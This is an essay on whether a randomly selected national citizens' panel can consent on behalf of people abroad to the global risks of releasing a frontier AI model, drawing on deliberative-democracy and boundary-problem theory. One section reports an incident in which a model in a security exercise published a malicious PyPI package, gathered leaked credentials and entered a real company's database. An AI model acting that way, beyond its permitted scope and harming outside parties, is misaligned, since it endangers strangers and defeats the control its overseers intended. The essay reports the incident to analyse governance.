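# Whether a national citizen panel can consent to AI risks borne by the whole world

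## What a national citizen panel would decide and who would bear the risk

A citizen panel is a group of ordinary people chosen by lottery to hear evidence on a public question, discuss it, and then advise or decide. Governments have convened such panels on abortion, climate policy and town planning. Some campaigners and scholars now want them for artificial intelligence, and in the most ambitious version a panel would decide whether a company may release a particular AI system. Suppose 150 residents of one country, chosen this way, spend several weekends studying a new frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time) and then vote on its release. The experts who brief them expect the model to speed up medical research but also see a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance, possibly small, of harm on the scale of very many deaths or worse. Such a failure could harm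 people in every country, though only one country's residents would have voted.

Developers now decide for themselves whether to release an AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a process in which release can go ahead once the risk counts as acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety rules, quotes one framework that leaves the final decision on deployment to the executive officers or their delegates. People abroad have no say now, so a national panel would not take any away from them. It would add a claim that the public had examined the risk and accepted it, but it is far from clear whom that claim would cover.

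### How a panel works

Choosing members by lottery is called sortition. In practice, organisers adjust the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which also had 150 members, is a well-documented case. *“Co-construction” in Deliberative Democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) dates its launch to 2019 and describes its task as proposing fair and effective climate measures. According to the convention organisers' account, the polling firm Harris Interactive drew more than 300,000 telephone numbers at random, about 2,000 for each seat, under a bailiff's supervision. Its staff then rang them to fill the seats, using criteria meant to make the group resemble the French population.

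*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025), a paper on how large a panel needs to be, names two aims for drawing its members. The panel should reflect the range of views in the population (representativeness), and all citizens should have an equal chance of taking part (selection fairness). The paper also adopts political theorist James Fishkin's standard that the panel's decision should come close to the one the entire population would reach if everybody deliberated. For a national panel, that population is the country's own, so even a perfect draw followed by perfect deliberation would yield that country's considered view, not necessarily the view of people elsewhere.

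The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, divides a panel's work after selection into phases. Members agree on the values that will guide them and hear from experts and interested parties. They weigh the evidence and look for common ground with trained facilitators, then write recommendations in their own words. The public authority responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. The time this takes varies considerably. For the cases it collected, the OECD set a minimum of one full day of face-to-face meetings. A 2025 assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, which the EPFL AI Center ran with the University of Geneva, met for four days.

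The OECD's sequence ends with an official's reply. A panel that controls a release would also need a binding vote and a threshold for approval. With 150 members, a simple majority is 76 and a two-thirds majority is 100, so 51 doubters could stop a release under the two-thirds rule but not under a simple majority. Whoever sets the threshold has therefore partly decided, before the panel votes, how much risk everyone will run.

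### Advising, setting a limit, approving a release

Calls for a citizen panel on AI can refer to quite different powers.

An advisory panel makes recommendations and someone else decides, although the panel's influence can come close to decision-making power. According to the French convention's official site, Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, the president promised to send its proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, to a vote in Parliament or straight into force. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–2018 considered abortion before the country held a referendum on it, but the electorate still made the final decision.

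A panel that sets a risk limit would decide how much danger is acceptable without examining particular models. It might rule that no model may carry more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills 10,000 people. Specialists would then measure each model against that limit, so one decision would govern many releases. However, nobody could yet certify a model against such a limit with much confidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that the leading companies rely on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, and that they often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require. Methods for combining different dangers (cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, the erosion of trust) into one overall judgement also remain underdeveloped.

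A panel that decides whether to approve a release would study the evidence on one model and vote yes or no, and a no vote would stop the developer from releasing it. The OECD overview *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* describes the nearest template, a rule requiring public deliberation before certain types of public decision, but that rule does not give the panel a veto.

The forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, August 2026) divides the possible work of citizens' assemblies by task. Xiyue argues that assemblies are suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear for those values, because these are questions about ends and there is time to deliberate. They are not suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which has to be done quickly and requires specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with a panel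 could itself be dangerous. For emergencies, Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do. Afterwards, an assembly can judge whether institutions behaved legitimately.

Xiyue's list does not include approving a release, which combines two of the listed tasks. It requires a value judgment about how much risk is tolerable and a technical estimate of how much risk the model carries. By Xiyue's reasoning, the panel should make only the value judgment and leave the estimate to evaluators. This division works well when evaluators agree. When their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, someone has to choose which to believe, and that choice largely determines whether the release is approved.

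Another difficulty is that Xiyue writes about how much risk a society is prepared to bear, which assumes that the people who set the level of risk are also the people who live with it. For a frontier model, only a small part of the people who live with the risk would set its level.

### What people have proposed for AI, and what exists

Pull the Plug, a British campaign founded in late 2025, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group helped organise a march in London in February 2026, and the coalition behind it asked the government to "implement" the assemblies' decisions, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak and noted that earlier movements had made the same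 demand with little success. One Project's *How to Make AI* also asks for assemblies with authority to set binding goals and constraints.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a more detailed scheme. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve two-year terms after three months of briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a developer trains into its models. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three; other companies could ignore them. The council would never vote on whether to release a model, but its choices would still affect people abroad. Frazier expects large firms and nonprofits to prefer models that meet the federal standard, and a developer that met it with one model sold worldwide would be selling foreign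 customers a model trained on values the council chose.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies", panels chosen by lottery that would agree to or refuse uses of a wider population's data on its behalf. This suits decisions about data because the panel is drawn from the people whose data is at stake. A national panel on frontier AI would not have the same justification, because the risks also fall on people in other countries.

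Other proposals seek a hearing for the public's views. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* calls for the new international bodies on AI to create "docking points" where they would consider the results of public deliberation. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* presents recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments. A few authors reject limiting deliberation to one country. Hélène Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang imagined a global assembly alongside local ones in *Fortune* (2023). Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) has national assemblies feed into a global one.

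As of 6 December 2026, no country appears to have given a citizen panel power over the deployment of an AI model. The panels on AI that have met so far have been advisory. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also run public input exercises, but DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out that the companies set the agenda and are not bound by the results. A legislature that wanted to give a panel binding power could draw on *Deliberation in legal texts* (Smith, Redman and Thorburn, 2026), which collects laws that establish deliberative processes, including the clauses that give them binding force.

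### Why the risk is not national

A 2026 incident shows how little national borders limit this technology. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security exercise in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account. After failing to find a way to pay for a phone number to register one, it used a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It then published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to get into a real security vendor's database.

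The damage was small compared with a catastrophe. The model kept to the exercise it had been given, and it ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into released products. But a larger failure could spread by the same route. Anyone with an internet connection can download from PyPI, so a faulty setting in one company's test reached strangers' machines, whatever country they were in.

A panel that votes on release would probably have met too late to prevent the incident, because Anthropic runs evaluations of this kind before release. The panel would also have heard incomplete evidence, since Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

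The aftermath supports Xiyue's doubts about diagnosis. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, saying the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had changed their minds. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity, they concluded that Mythos 5 had discounted strong signs that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. If the people with the fullest access to the model needed weeks to reach that conclusion, 150 lay members would not have reached it. But the earlier diagnosis also reflected better on the company, which is a reason for a panel to want experts from outside it. Anthropic has since signed an agreement for METR, an outside evaluator, to investigate.

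A model reaches still more people once its developer releases it. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a single week. For products like this, approval in the host country (the country whose panel decides, or where a test or deployment takes place) comes close to approval everywhere.

A country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, has about 4% of the world's 8.3 billion people. If a panel of 150 is drawn from all its residents, each has about a one in 2.3 million chance of a seat, and people in other countries have no chance. A worldwide lottery for the same 150 seats would give the host country about six.

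A resident gains little from her own chance of a seat, which at one in 2.3 million is close to zero. She benefits mainly because the draw aims at a group that resembles the residents, so people in situations much like hers will probably be on the panel. A farmer in Bangladesh has no chance of a seat and is not part of the population the panel is meant to resemble.

Suppose a failure kills one person in every thousand, evenly across the world. The host country loses 340,000 people and the rest of the world loses almost eight million, or 23 deaths abroad for each one at home. Real harms would spread less evenly. A software attack would hit the most connected countries hardest, probably including the host, while an engineered disease would do the most harm where hospitals are few. In either case, most of the wages and taxes a successful developer pays go to the host country.

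### What a yes and a no would each have to do

Suppose 110 of the 150 panel members vote to release the model, and a year later it disables hospitals in Nairobi. The developer and the host government will cite the vote in their defense. That may answer a complaint from the host country's own citizens, who were eligible for selection to the panel. The patients in Nairobi were not eligible, and the question is whether the panel's approval can bind them or excuse anything the host country has done to them.

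If 110 members instead vote against, their refusal imposes no new danger on anyone abroad, though it may withhold a useful medicine, so the lack of foreign consent is much less of a problem. But the refusal may not prevent the risk, because a rival developer in another country may have no panel to face. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) observes that Washington and Beijing each have strong reasons not to slow down first. If a comparable model comes out elsewhere four months later, the patients in Nairobi face much the same risk as if the panel had said yes.

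## Whether one country's panel can give consent for people abroad

A developer who answers the patients in Nairobi by citing the panel's vote is claiming that the panel agreed to the risk for them. Critics of AI often complain that the people affected never consented. Daily Maverick quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris: "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". A national panel would replace those six people with 150, but whether the 150 could consent for the rest of the world depends on what counts as consent.

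A person consents to a risk when she knows roughly what it is, is free to refuse it, and agrees to it herself or through someone she has authorised. Consent changes what other people may do to her. It permits a surgeon to cut her, which would otherwise be assault even if the operation succeeded. Consent is also personal, so one patient's signature does not let the surgeon operate on another, however similar their illnesses.

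Consent is different from benefit, because a decision can do somebody good without her agreement. It is also different from legitimacy, which *Open Democracy* (Landemore, 2020) defines as being morally entitled to rule or issue binding commands. People who voted against a tax, for example, have not consented to it, but most would accept that they have to pay.

Someone could argue in four ways that the patients in Nairobi consented: they agreed themselves, someone they had authorised agreed for them, the panel resembled them closely enough to agree in their place, or they would have agreed if asked.

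### Their own agreement

The simplest argument has two premises. The first is that anyone who knows about a risk and freely accepts it has consented to it. The second is that the patients knew about the model and accepted it, because they used it or raised no objection. If both are true, the patients consented, but their consent does not depend on the panel.

In any case, the second premise is false. Some people in Nairobi may have clicked through the model's terms of use, but users who accept that the model may give wrong answers haven't also agreed to risk their hospital shutting down. Many of the patients will never have used the model.

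Landemore considers whether the silence of people who take no part can ever authorise a decision, using a Finnish experiment in which the public helped to draft a law online. About 700 of the site's 7,000 visitors registered and took part, and one participant told the researchers that the discussion had gone rather well without their help. She takes this as a hint that quiet visitors may tacitly authorise the active ones. She does not extend the idea to people who never opened the site, most of whom probably did not know about it, and she warns that silence can also express refusal. She thinks tacit authorisation is plausible only under narrow conditions, such as an event with heavy media coverage and regular, trustworthy polling, or a small community where nearly everyone knows what is happening and has the means to join in. Polls showing that most Kenyans favoured the release would come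 closer to authorisation than silence does, although someone answering a poll has not studied the evidence and cannot stop the release by saying no.

### Authorised representation

People often consent through others. A lawyer with a power of attorney can sell a client's house, and the sale binds the client. The argument from authorisation applies this to the panel. Its premises are that anyone I have authorised can consent for me, within the limits I set, and that people abroad have authorised the panel. Its conclusion is that the panel's consent counts as theirs.

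The political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four senses of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets them out. Formalistic representation concerns how a representative gets the power to act (authorisation) and how she answers for what she does (accountability). Descriptive representation concerns how far she resembles the people she represents, symbolic representation concerns what she means to them, and substantive representation concerns what she does in their interest. A panel might represent people abroad well in the substantive sense, by taking their interests seriously, but it could consent on their behalf only if it had been authorised to do so.

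Landemore argues that a representative body has democratic legitimacy only if a majority of the people it claims to represent has authorised either its members or the method of choosing them. A panel chosen by lottery can meet this condition, even though nobody votes for its individual members, because voters can authorise the lottery itself. By contrast, she holds that a panel convened by academics as a pilot is democratic in its composition, because its members are randomly selected, but has no right to anyone's obedience.

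A national panel has less standing to speak for people abroad than that pilot has to speak for the people in its draw. People abroad did not authorise the lottery and were not in it. Even unanimous support in the host country would come from only about 4% of the people exposed to the risk. Landemore illustrates an absurd claim to represent others by imagining that she announces at the United Nations, with her mother's approval, that she speaks for the people of Botswana. A panel that spoke for Kenyans under another country's statute would be far more serious, but the approval behind it would also come from people who are not Kenyans.

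Kenya's parliament could pass a law, or its government could sign a treaty, authorising the panel to decide for Kenyans on certain models. Kenyans' own institutions would then have authorised the panel's consent, at least to the extent that a parliament can consent for people who voted against it. (An unelected government would have a much weaker claim to consent for its population.) So authorised representation can work, but only after people abroad have given the authorisation, which the host country cannot give for them.

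### Resemblance

The case for choosing members by lottery relies heavily on the panel's resemblance to the people it represents. Someone might extend this case to people abroad by arguing that the panel resembles them too, that a group resembling them will decide as they would with the same evidence, and that a group's agreement counts as theirs when it decides as they would.

The organisers of a national panel match it only to the country's own residents. A 40-year-old nurse on the panel shares an age and a job with a 40-year-old nurse in Nairobi, but they may differ in what matters for this vote, such as whether their hospitals can run without computers or whether their patients could afford the new medicines. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) discusses a survey by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien. Respondents were more willing to accept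 an assembly's decision if they saw its members as people like themselves. They wanted enough of the members to share the particular trait relevant to the issue, as well as being ordinary citizens.

Even if the panel happened to match the population of Kenya in every relevant way, the argument would still fail because its last premise is false. My identical twin might make every choice I would make, but she still could not sign the consent form for my operation.

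Politicians have claimed before to represent people who never authorised them. Pitkin describes how Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician, thought representatives represented interests, which he took to be objective and not attached to particular people. On that view, a member of parliament could look after an interest even if the people who held it had no part in choosing him. British ministers told the American colonists that they had this sort of "virtual" representation in Parliament, and the colonists rejected it. Landemore accepts that panels chosen by lottery are also a form of virtual representation, or representation without consent. She argues that the modern forms differ from the old one because their process is genuinely inclusive, whereas women, people without property and the colonists had no chance of entering Parliament. People abroad have no chance of entering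 a national panel, so for them it is virtual representation of the old sort.

### Hypothetical consent

The remaining argument is that if people would agree to a risk when fully informed, others may treat them as having agreed, even if they haven't. According to this argument, people abroad would agree to this release because they stand to gain more than they lose, so the panel may proceed as if it had their consent.

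Relying on hypothetical consent is sometimes sound. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the patient can't answer and would die if the surgeon waited. But people in Nairobi can be asked, and an AI release can usually wait. Landemore dismisses hypothetical consent as "simply put, no consent at all".

The premise about gains is also harder to establish than it looks. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure that kills one person in every thousand worldwide, and that medicines discovered with its help will save 100,000 lives. The failure would kill 8.3 million people, so the expected toll (deaths multiplied by probability) is 8,300, and the gain is about twelve times the expected loss. But suppose a region of one billion people cannot afford most of these medicines, so that only 500 of the lives saved are there. Its expected loss is 1,000 lives, twice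 its gain. People in that region would have good reason to refuse the release, even though it benefits the world as a whole.

Predicting what people would accept also requires knowing what they value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the dominant approach to studying existential risk does not represent the values of most human beings. It rests on utilitarian (welfare adds up across people), transhumanist (technology should enhance human beings) and longtermist (the far future matters enormously) assumptions, and treats a catastrophe as the loss of a very large quantity of value. An evaluator who shared those assumptions might conclude that people abroad would accept a gamble that most of them would in fact reject.

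Still, if every group abroad did stand to gain, the host country could say that it had acted for their good without asking them. That may be a respectable justification, and it is more honest than claiming their consent.

### Can a panel bind even its own country?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont argues that a panel may not bind even its own country's citizens if they did not deliberate with it. She calls giving a panel that power "rule of the randomly selected", a phrase quoted in the review *Juridicocratic Shortcuts to the Long Participatory Road of Democracy?*.

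She starts from self-government. Citizens of a democracy have to live under laws that many of them opposed. She argues that this is only coercion unless the winners give the losers reasons the losers could come to accept as their own. When a panel decides, everyone outside its 150 members receives the result without having worked through the reasons.

Everyone else then has to defer blindly, in Lafont's term. A person defers blindly if she has no reason to expect the decider to choose what she herself would choose if she had the relevant information and thought it over. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. Someone who knows nothing about pensions can still have good reason to follow a party that shares her values, so her deference is not blind. Deferring willingly does not solve the problem. Lafont argues that citizens who authorised a dictator would not be living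 in a democracy, even if they could revoke the authorisation later.

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, disputes the claim that a panel, as a fair sample of the public, gives the public's own judgment with better information. She argues that a fair sample of a divided public is itself divided. If the panel splits 110 to 40, a citizen who was not there cannot tell which group she would have joined. Members also arrive with roughly the public's opinions but change them through deliberation, as intended, so by the end they no longer mirror the public. Lafont calls presenting their conclusion as the voice of the people "usurpation".

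Lafont's point about division proves somewhat less than she wants. If the sample is fair, a resident picked at random has about a 73% chance of siding with the 110, so they have some reason to expect to agree with the majority, unless they know that their values are unusual. Lafont accepts that people do not follow a majority blindly if they have good grounds to think that majority rule will most often give them what they want. A patient in Nairobi cannot reason this way, because the population the organisers sampled does not include her.

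In reply to Lafont's earlier work, Landemore argues that millions of people can vote but cannot deliberate together, if deliberation means exchanging arguments as free and equal individuals. No country could make all its decisions through exercises like France's Great National Debate of 2019, which put ordinary politics on hold for nearly two months, or Brazil's national policy conferences, which take a year from the first local meetings to the final session. She prefers deliberation in a small group to none at all, provided that the group stays open to outside contributions and that a majority has authorised how its members are chosen. Elected assemblies already decide for everyone else, and she sees no reason to deny the same power to a properly authorised panel.

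For ordinary legislation this seems a good reply. But Landemore says panels should not be "making the decisions on momentous issues" and that a referendum should sometimes follow their work. Releasing a model that might kill millions is surely momentous. So neither author gives much support to letting a panel make the final decision on such a release, even for its own country.

Lafont supports using panels as advisers. In passages from her book reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), she argues that when a panel's considered opinion differs from the public's, minorities can use it to challenge the majority. Objectors abroad could use a panel in the same way. A foreign government is harder to dismiss when it quotes 40 dissenters who heard all the evidence than when it quotes its own officials.

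### What is left of the reply for people abroad

Adding a referendum would meet much of Lafont's objection at home but would not help people abroad, who could not vote in it. Residents who think the panel chose badly can also elect a legislature that will overrule or abolish it, while people abroad can only protest, sue or ask their own governments to retaliate. Rotating the panel's seats does not help people abroad either, because only residents can serve. Landemore reports that in the German-speaking community of Belgium, which has about 76,000 inhabitants and a permanent citizens' council of 29, a resident has a 67% chance of serving at some point in their life.

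Some of her arguments also apply to people abroad. She points out that random selection makes it hard to bribe decision-makers in advance, because nobody knows who they will be, and a panel that a developer cannot bribe is safer for everyone. A panel can also accept contributions from foreigners. When Iceland drafted a new constitution in the early 2010s, anyone in the world could comment online, which gave an American who owned property there a chance to raise her concerns. Commenting let foreigners be heard but did not give them a vote. A person in Nairobi may well prefer 150 independent people to a company's executives, but that preference does not authorise either group to decide.

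Lafont asks why, if panels deserve power because they decide well, they should include only citizens, when including some foreigners might improve the decision. On frontier AI the answer is not obvious, since a Kenyan doctor knows things about the likely damage that no resident of the host country does. Defenders of an all-national panel can say instead that it deserves power because it mirrors the nation, but that would give it authority only within the nation.

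Landemore argues in her final chapter that a democracy should never start a war, even a commercial one, without first deliberating with democratic representatives of all the people likely to be involved, including those abroad. Releasing an AI system that puts the whole world at risk seems to require at least as much consultation. Lafont's principle is harder to apply because it concerns people who must obey a law, and a release endangers people abroad without requiring them to do anything. That danger would entitle them to a say under the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in it, but that principle has critics.

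### Approving and refusing

A panel has far less need for consent from people abroad when it refuses a model than when it approves one, because a refusal leaves those people as they were. Similarly, a man who wants to store explosives against his neighbour's wall needs the neighbour's permission, but he needs nobody's permission to decide against it.

But people abroad might have been better off if the panel had approved the model. On the figures used earlier, it would have led to medicines that saved 100,000 lives, many of them abroad, and nobody asked those people either. The expected loss of life from refusing the model is twelve times that from approving it. The panel also stopped a developer who was willing to supply something useful, so a sick person abroad can complain that it blocked a treatment, which is a more serious complaint than that it failed to offer one.

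The seriousness of the charge depends on an old dispute in moral philosophy over whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Someone who counts only outcomes will say that it is not, and that on these numbers the panel should have approved the release. Someone who thinks that people have a strong right not to be endangered, and only a weaker claim to be helped, will demand much more justification for an approval than for a refusal. Anyone who cares about consent already leans towards the second position, because there would be little point in asking permission if only the totals mattered.

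A refusal is also easier to undo than an approval. Another panel can reverse a refusal next year, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe or reliably recall a model once its developer has published its files for download. Refusals can still do permanent harm if people die waiting for a medicine, which is a reason to make them temporary and set a date to review the evidence.

People abroad can learn more from a panel's refusal than from its approval. Residents of the host country have more reason than others to accept the risk, because they share in the developer's success. If they refuse it anyway, people with less to gain can take that as a warning. But residents may accept it for rewards that people abroad will not share. A high threshold for approval would make acceptance somewhat more reassuring, but even a unanimous panel would include nobody from other countries.

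### Exported risk, unanimity and legitimacy at home

Defenders of a national panel can point out that states routinely expose foreigners to risk and rarely ask them first. Smoke from coal plants drifts across borders, airliners fly over other countries' cities, and laboratories handle pathogens that could start an epidemic anywhere. If these risks are acceptable without foreigners' consent, it is hard to see why an AI release should require it.

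These examples show that an act can be permissible without consent, not that the panel gave consent. Some of them also differ from frontier AI. The risks of air travel are roughly reciprocal, since each country's aircraft fly over the others and all of them benefit, and a single crash does limited damage. With frontier AI, a few countries create a risk that everyone bears, and the worst case is vastly larger. Where an exported risk is one-sided, as smoke often is, the people downwind do complain, and telling them that states have always done this does not address their complaint. The comparison is fair for a model whose worst failure would resemble that of ordinary software, but it becomes less convincing as the possible harm grows.

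A more serious objection is that worldwide consent is impossible. If one person in ten million refused, 830 people could veto every AI release, and by the same rule every new power station and vaccine programme. Landemore makes the same objection to consent theories of government in general. An elected government lacks the agreement of those who voted against it, and she finds no explanation of how some people's consent could count as authorisation by everyone. Tracing consent back to an original agreement on the rules does not help, because no society is known to have agreed on them unanimously. A few philosophers, such as the anarchist Robert Paul Wolff, accept that all existing governments are therefore illegitimate. Landemore concludes instead that legitimacy must rest on something other than individual consent.

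Landemore is right that nobody can obtain everyone's consent, but it does not follow that 150 people from one country can give it. If anything, the panel's yes is not consent even at home, because 40 members voted no and the residents who were not selected never had the chance to agree. In place of unanimity, Landemore requires authorisation by a majority of the people represented, along with a sound process and good results. A national panel could have that majority at home but not worldwide. There are also options between giving 8.3 billion people a veto each and giving 96% of them no say. For example, a release could require the agreement of most of the governments whose people are at risk, without bringing everything to a halt.

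The most modest defence gives up the word "consent" and claims only that a panel makes the decision more legitimate at home. That seems correct, and the panel may add some legitimacy abroad too. Landemore compares the sources of legitimacy to buckets that must reach a minimum level, though an overfull one can sometimes make up for one that is nearly empty. She distinguishes who takes part in a decision, how they make it, and how good the results are. People abroad have no part in a national panel, but they can judge the other two, for example by asking whether it heard witnesses from poorer countries and whether its reasons would make sense to someone in Nairobi. A panel that did well on both counts would deserve some respect from them. But they would still have had no say in its decision, so a government could not adequately answer foreign critics by citing its own citizens' approval.

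One country's panel cannot consent for people abroad unless they, or institutions they have authorised, give it that power. Selecting or briefing the panel better does not change this. Argument alone can establish that, but only surveys and experiments can show how much weight the panel's members would actually give to deaths abroad. Members might give a death abroad no weight, the same weight as a death at home, or something in between.

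## Philosophical tests of who should have a say

Suppose the host country accepts that its panel cannot consent for people abroad, and its government proposes to give them some of the seats. Someone has to approve that change. If only the host country's residents vote on it, people abroad have no part in the decision. If everyone in the world votes, people abroad get a say before the vote has settled whether they should have one. A preliminary vote on who should take part would raise the same question, and so would any vote held to settle that one.

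Political theorists call the question of who should have a say the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan gave the standard statement of it in his 1983 essay *Democratic Theory and the Boundary Problem*. A democratic vote needs a set of voters before it can begin, so it cannot be used to choose them. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh, 2008) quotes Whelan's conclusion that this is a matter "that cannot be decided democratically". *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman, 2022) includes his admission that this casts some doubt on every later vote, however fair, because earlier, undemocratic decisions about membership helped to determine the result.

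A vote can't settle who gets to vote, but philosophers have proposed several principles that might. We can compare them using the same risky model. It has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person in every thousand, so each person alive faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. Suppose a panel of 100 will vote on whether to release it. How many seats should go to the host country's residents, who are 4% of humanity?

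### Everyone with interests at stake

The philosopher Robert Goodin examines who should have a say in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He first considers the view that any set of voters will do, since democratic theory can't choose between them. That view would make white-ruled Rhodesia a democracy because the people it allowed to vote did vote, a conclusion few theorists accept.

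Most electorates follow territory and nationality. Goodin thinks the reason is that people who live close together or share a history keep affecting one another's interests. The match is loose, however, because people may have more to do with strangers overseas than with their neighbours. If shared interests are the reason for grouping neighbours together, it makes more sense to group people by their interests directly, which leads to the all-affected principle. Goodin prefers this principle to a rule that counts only the people a law binds. For example, a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but also affects fishermen from other countries.

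The obvious definition of "affected", which counts only the people a decision actually affects, is circular. It makes the right to take part depend on the outcome, which itself depends on who takes part. The patients in Nairobi had a claim to a seat if the panel approves the model and their hospitals shut down, but not if the panel refuses it, because then nothing changes for them.

Giving a say to the people whom the decision will probably affect would work no better in this case. Nobody at home or abroad is likely to die, so nobody would get a say because of the danger, even though the failure would kill 8.3 million people.

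Goodin therefore includes everyone the decision might affect, meaning each person whose position would change from the status quo under at least one possible outcome of the vote. For the model, that is everyone alive. A worldwide lottery for the 100 seats would give about four to residents of the host country.

Goodin then applies the principle to the choice of agenda. Somebody chose to ask the panel about this release rather than, say, whether the developer should pay for backup systems in Kenyan hospitals. The people who would have gained from the other question have an interest in who sets the agenda, and because almost anything could go on an agenda, almost everyone has such an interest. Goodin concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". The patients in Nairobi could then vote on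 the host country's school budget as well as on the model.

One can accept Goodin's move from actual to possible effects but reject his move from actual to possible agendas. People vote before they know the outcome, which is a good reason to include everyone it might harm. It is much less clear that a proposal nobody has made should count like one that is up for decision. This distinction hardly matters for a dangerous model, because releasing it is enough to put everyone at risk.

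In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) discuss a similar case from a novel, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. They ask what would follow if Americans expected to benefit and fully supported him. Under the all-affected principle, people in countries that would suffer worse storms should still have a say. A national panel that approved an AI model would be in much the same position as those Americans.

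### Nozick's suitors

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known counterexample to the idea that having a lot at stake in a decision is enough to give a person a vote on it. In his example, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), four men propose marriage to one woman. Her answer will greatly affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries.

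The political theorist David Miller offers more everyday examples in a paper in Bowman's collection. Job applicants care a lot about an appointment and can demand that the selection committee judge them impartially, but they can't demand to sit on it. The same goes for employees of firms bidding for a government contract. Miller infers that people whose interests are at stake can usually demand that those interests be given due weight, but can only sometimes demand a part in the decision. If the patients in Nairobi are like the applicants, the panel has to take their interests seriously but doesn't have to give them a seat.

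One reply is to give more votes to people with more at stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). The woman has more at stake than any of the four suitors. If her stake is 10 and each of theirs is 2, she holds 10 of the 18 votes and decides alone. But if each suitor's stake rises to 3, together they hold 12 of the 22 votes and can marry her off against her will. Her right to choose shouldn't depend on how desperate the suitors are. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would say that only she has a stake in matters concerning her body and movements. But a man she turns down also loses something, so this answer works only if his disappointment is not the kind of interest that counts as a stake.

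A better reply is to say openly that only some interests count. Fung and Gray describe versions of the principle that count only fundamental interests, or those that justice protects. None of the suitors in Nozick's example was entitled to marry the woman, so her refusal takes away nothing that belonged to them, whereas the patients in Nairobi are entitled not to be killed. Nozick could accept this distinction, since he set aside actions that violate people's rights before asking who should have a say in the rest. His example supports a woman's right to decide about her own life, but it gives little support to a developer whose decision puts other people's lives at risk.

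Still, a right not to be killed differs from a right to vote. Fung and Gray report an objection by the political theorist Anna Stilz that votes often protect vital interests badly, because a minority can be outvoted. Kenya has less than 1% of the world's people, so it could expect less than one seat in 100 on a worldwide panel. A Kenyan might reasonably prefer a ban on releasing such models over a small chance of helping to decide on each one.

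### Everyone under a state's coercion

Many theorists think the all-affected principle includes too many people. They prefer the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those whom a government can coerce. Arash Abizadeh defends his version of it by appealing to personal autonomy. He argues that coercion puts one person under another's will, which is objectionable even when it leaves her plenty of options, as with a slave who has a generous master. A state that coerces people therefore needs to justify itself to them, and for a democrat this means that they must be able to take part in the decision.

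Abizadeh applies this to borders. Fences, armed guards and deportation coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so he argues that foreigners should help decide how a state controls its border. He rejects the idea that a "people" with a will of its own exists before politics. He thinks the group to whom democratic decisions must be justified has no natural limit, which removes Whelan's problem.

These conclusions are nearly as radical as Goodin's, but they do not help the patients in Nairobi. The developer doesn't give them orders or threaten them, and if the model fails and kills them, it does so by accident, not to make them obey. On a strict reading, residents of the host country would hold all 100 seats. Kenyans would have a claim to a say in the host country's border policy if its guards turned them away, but not in the release of a model that might kill them.

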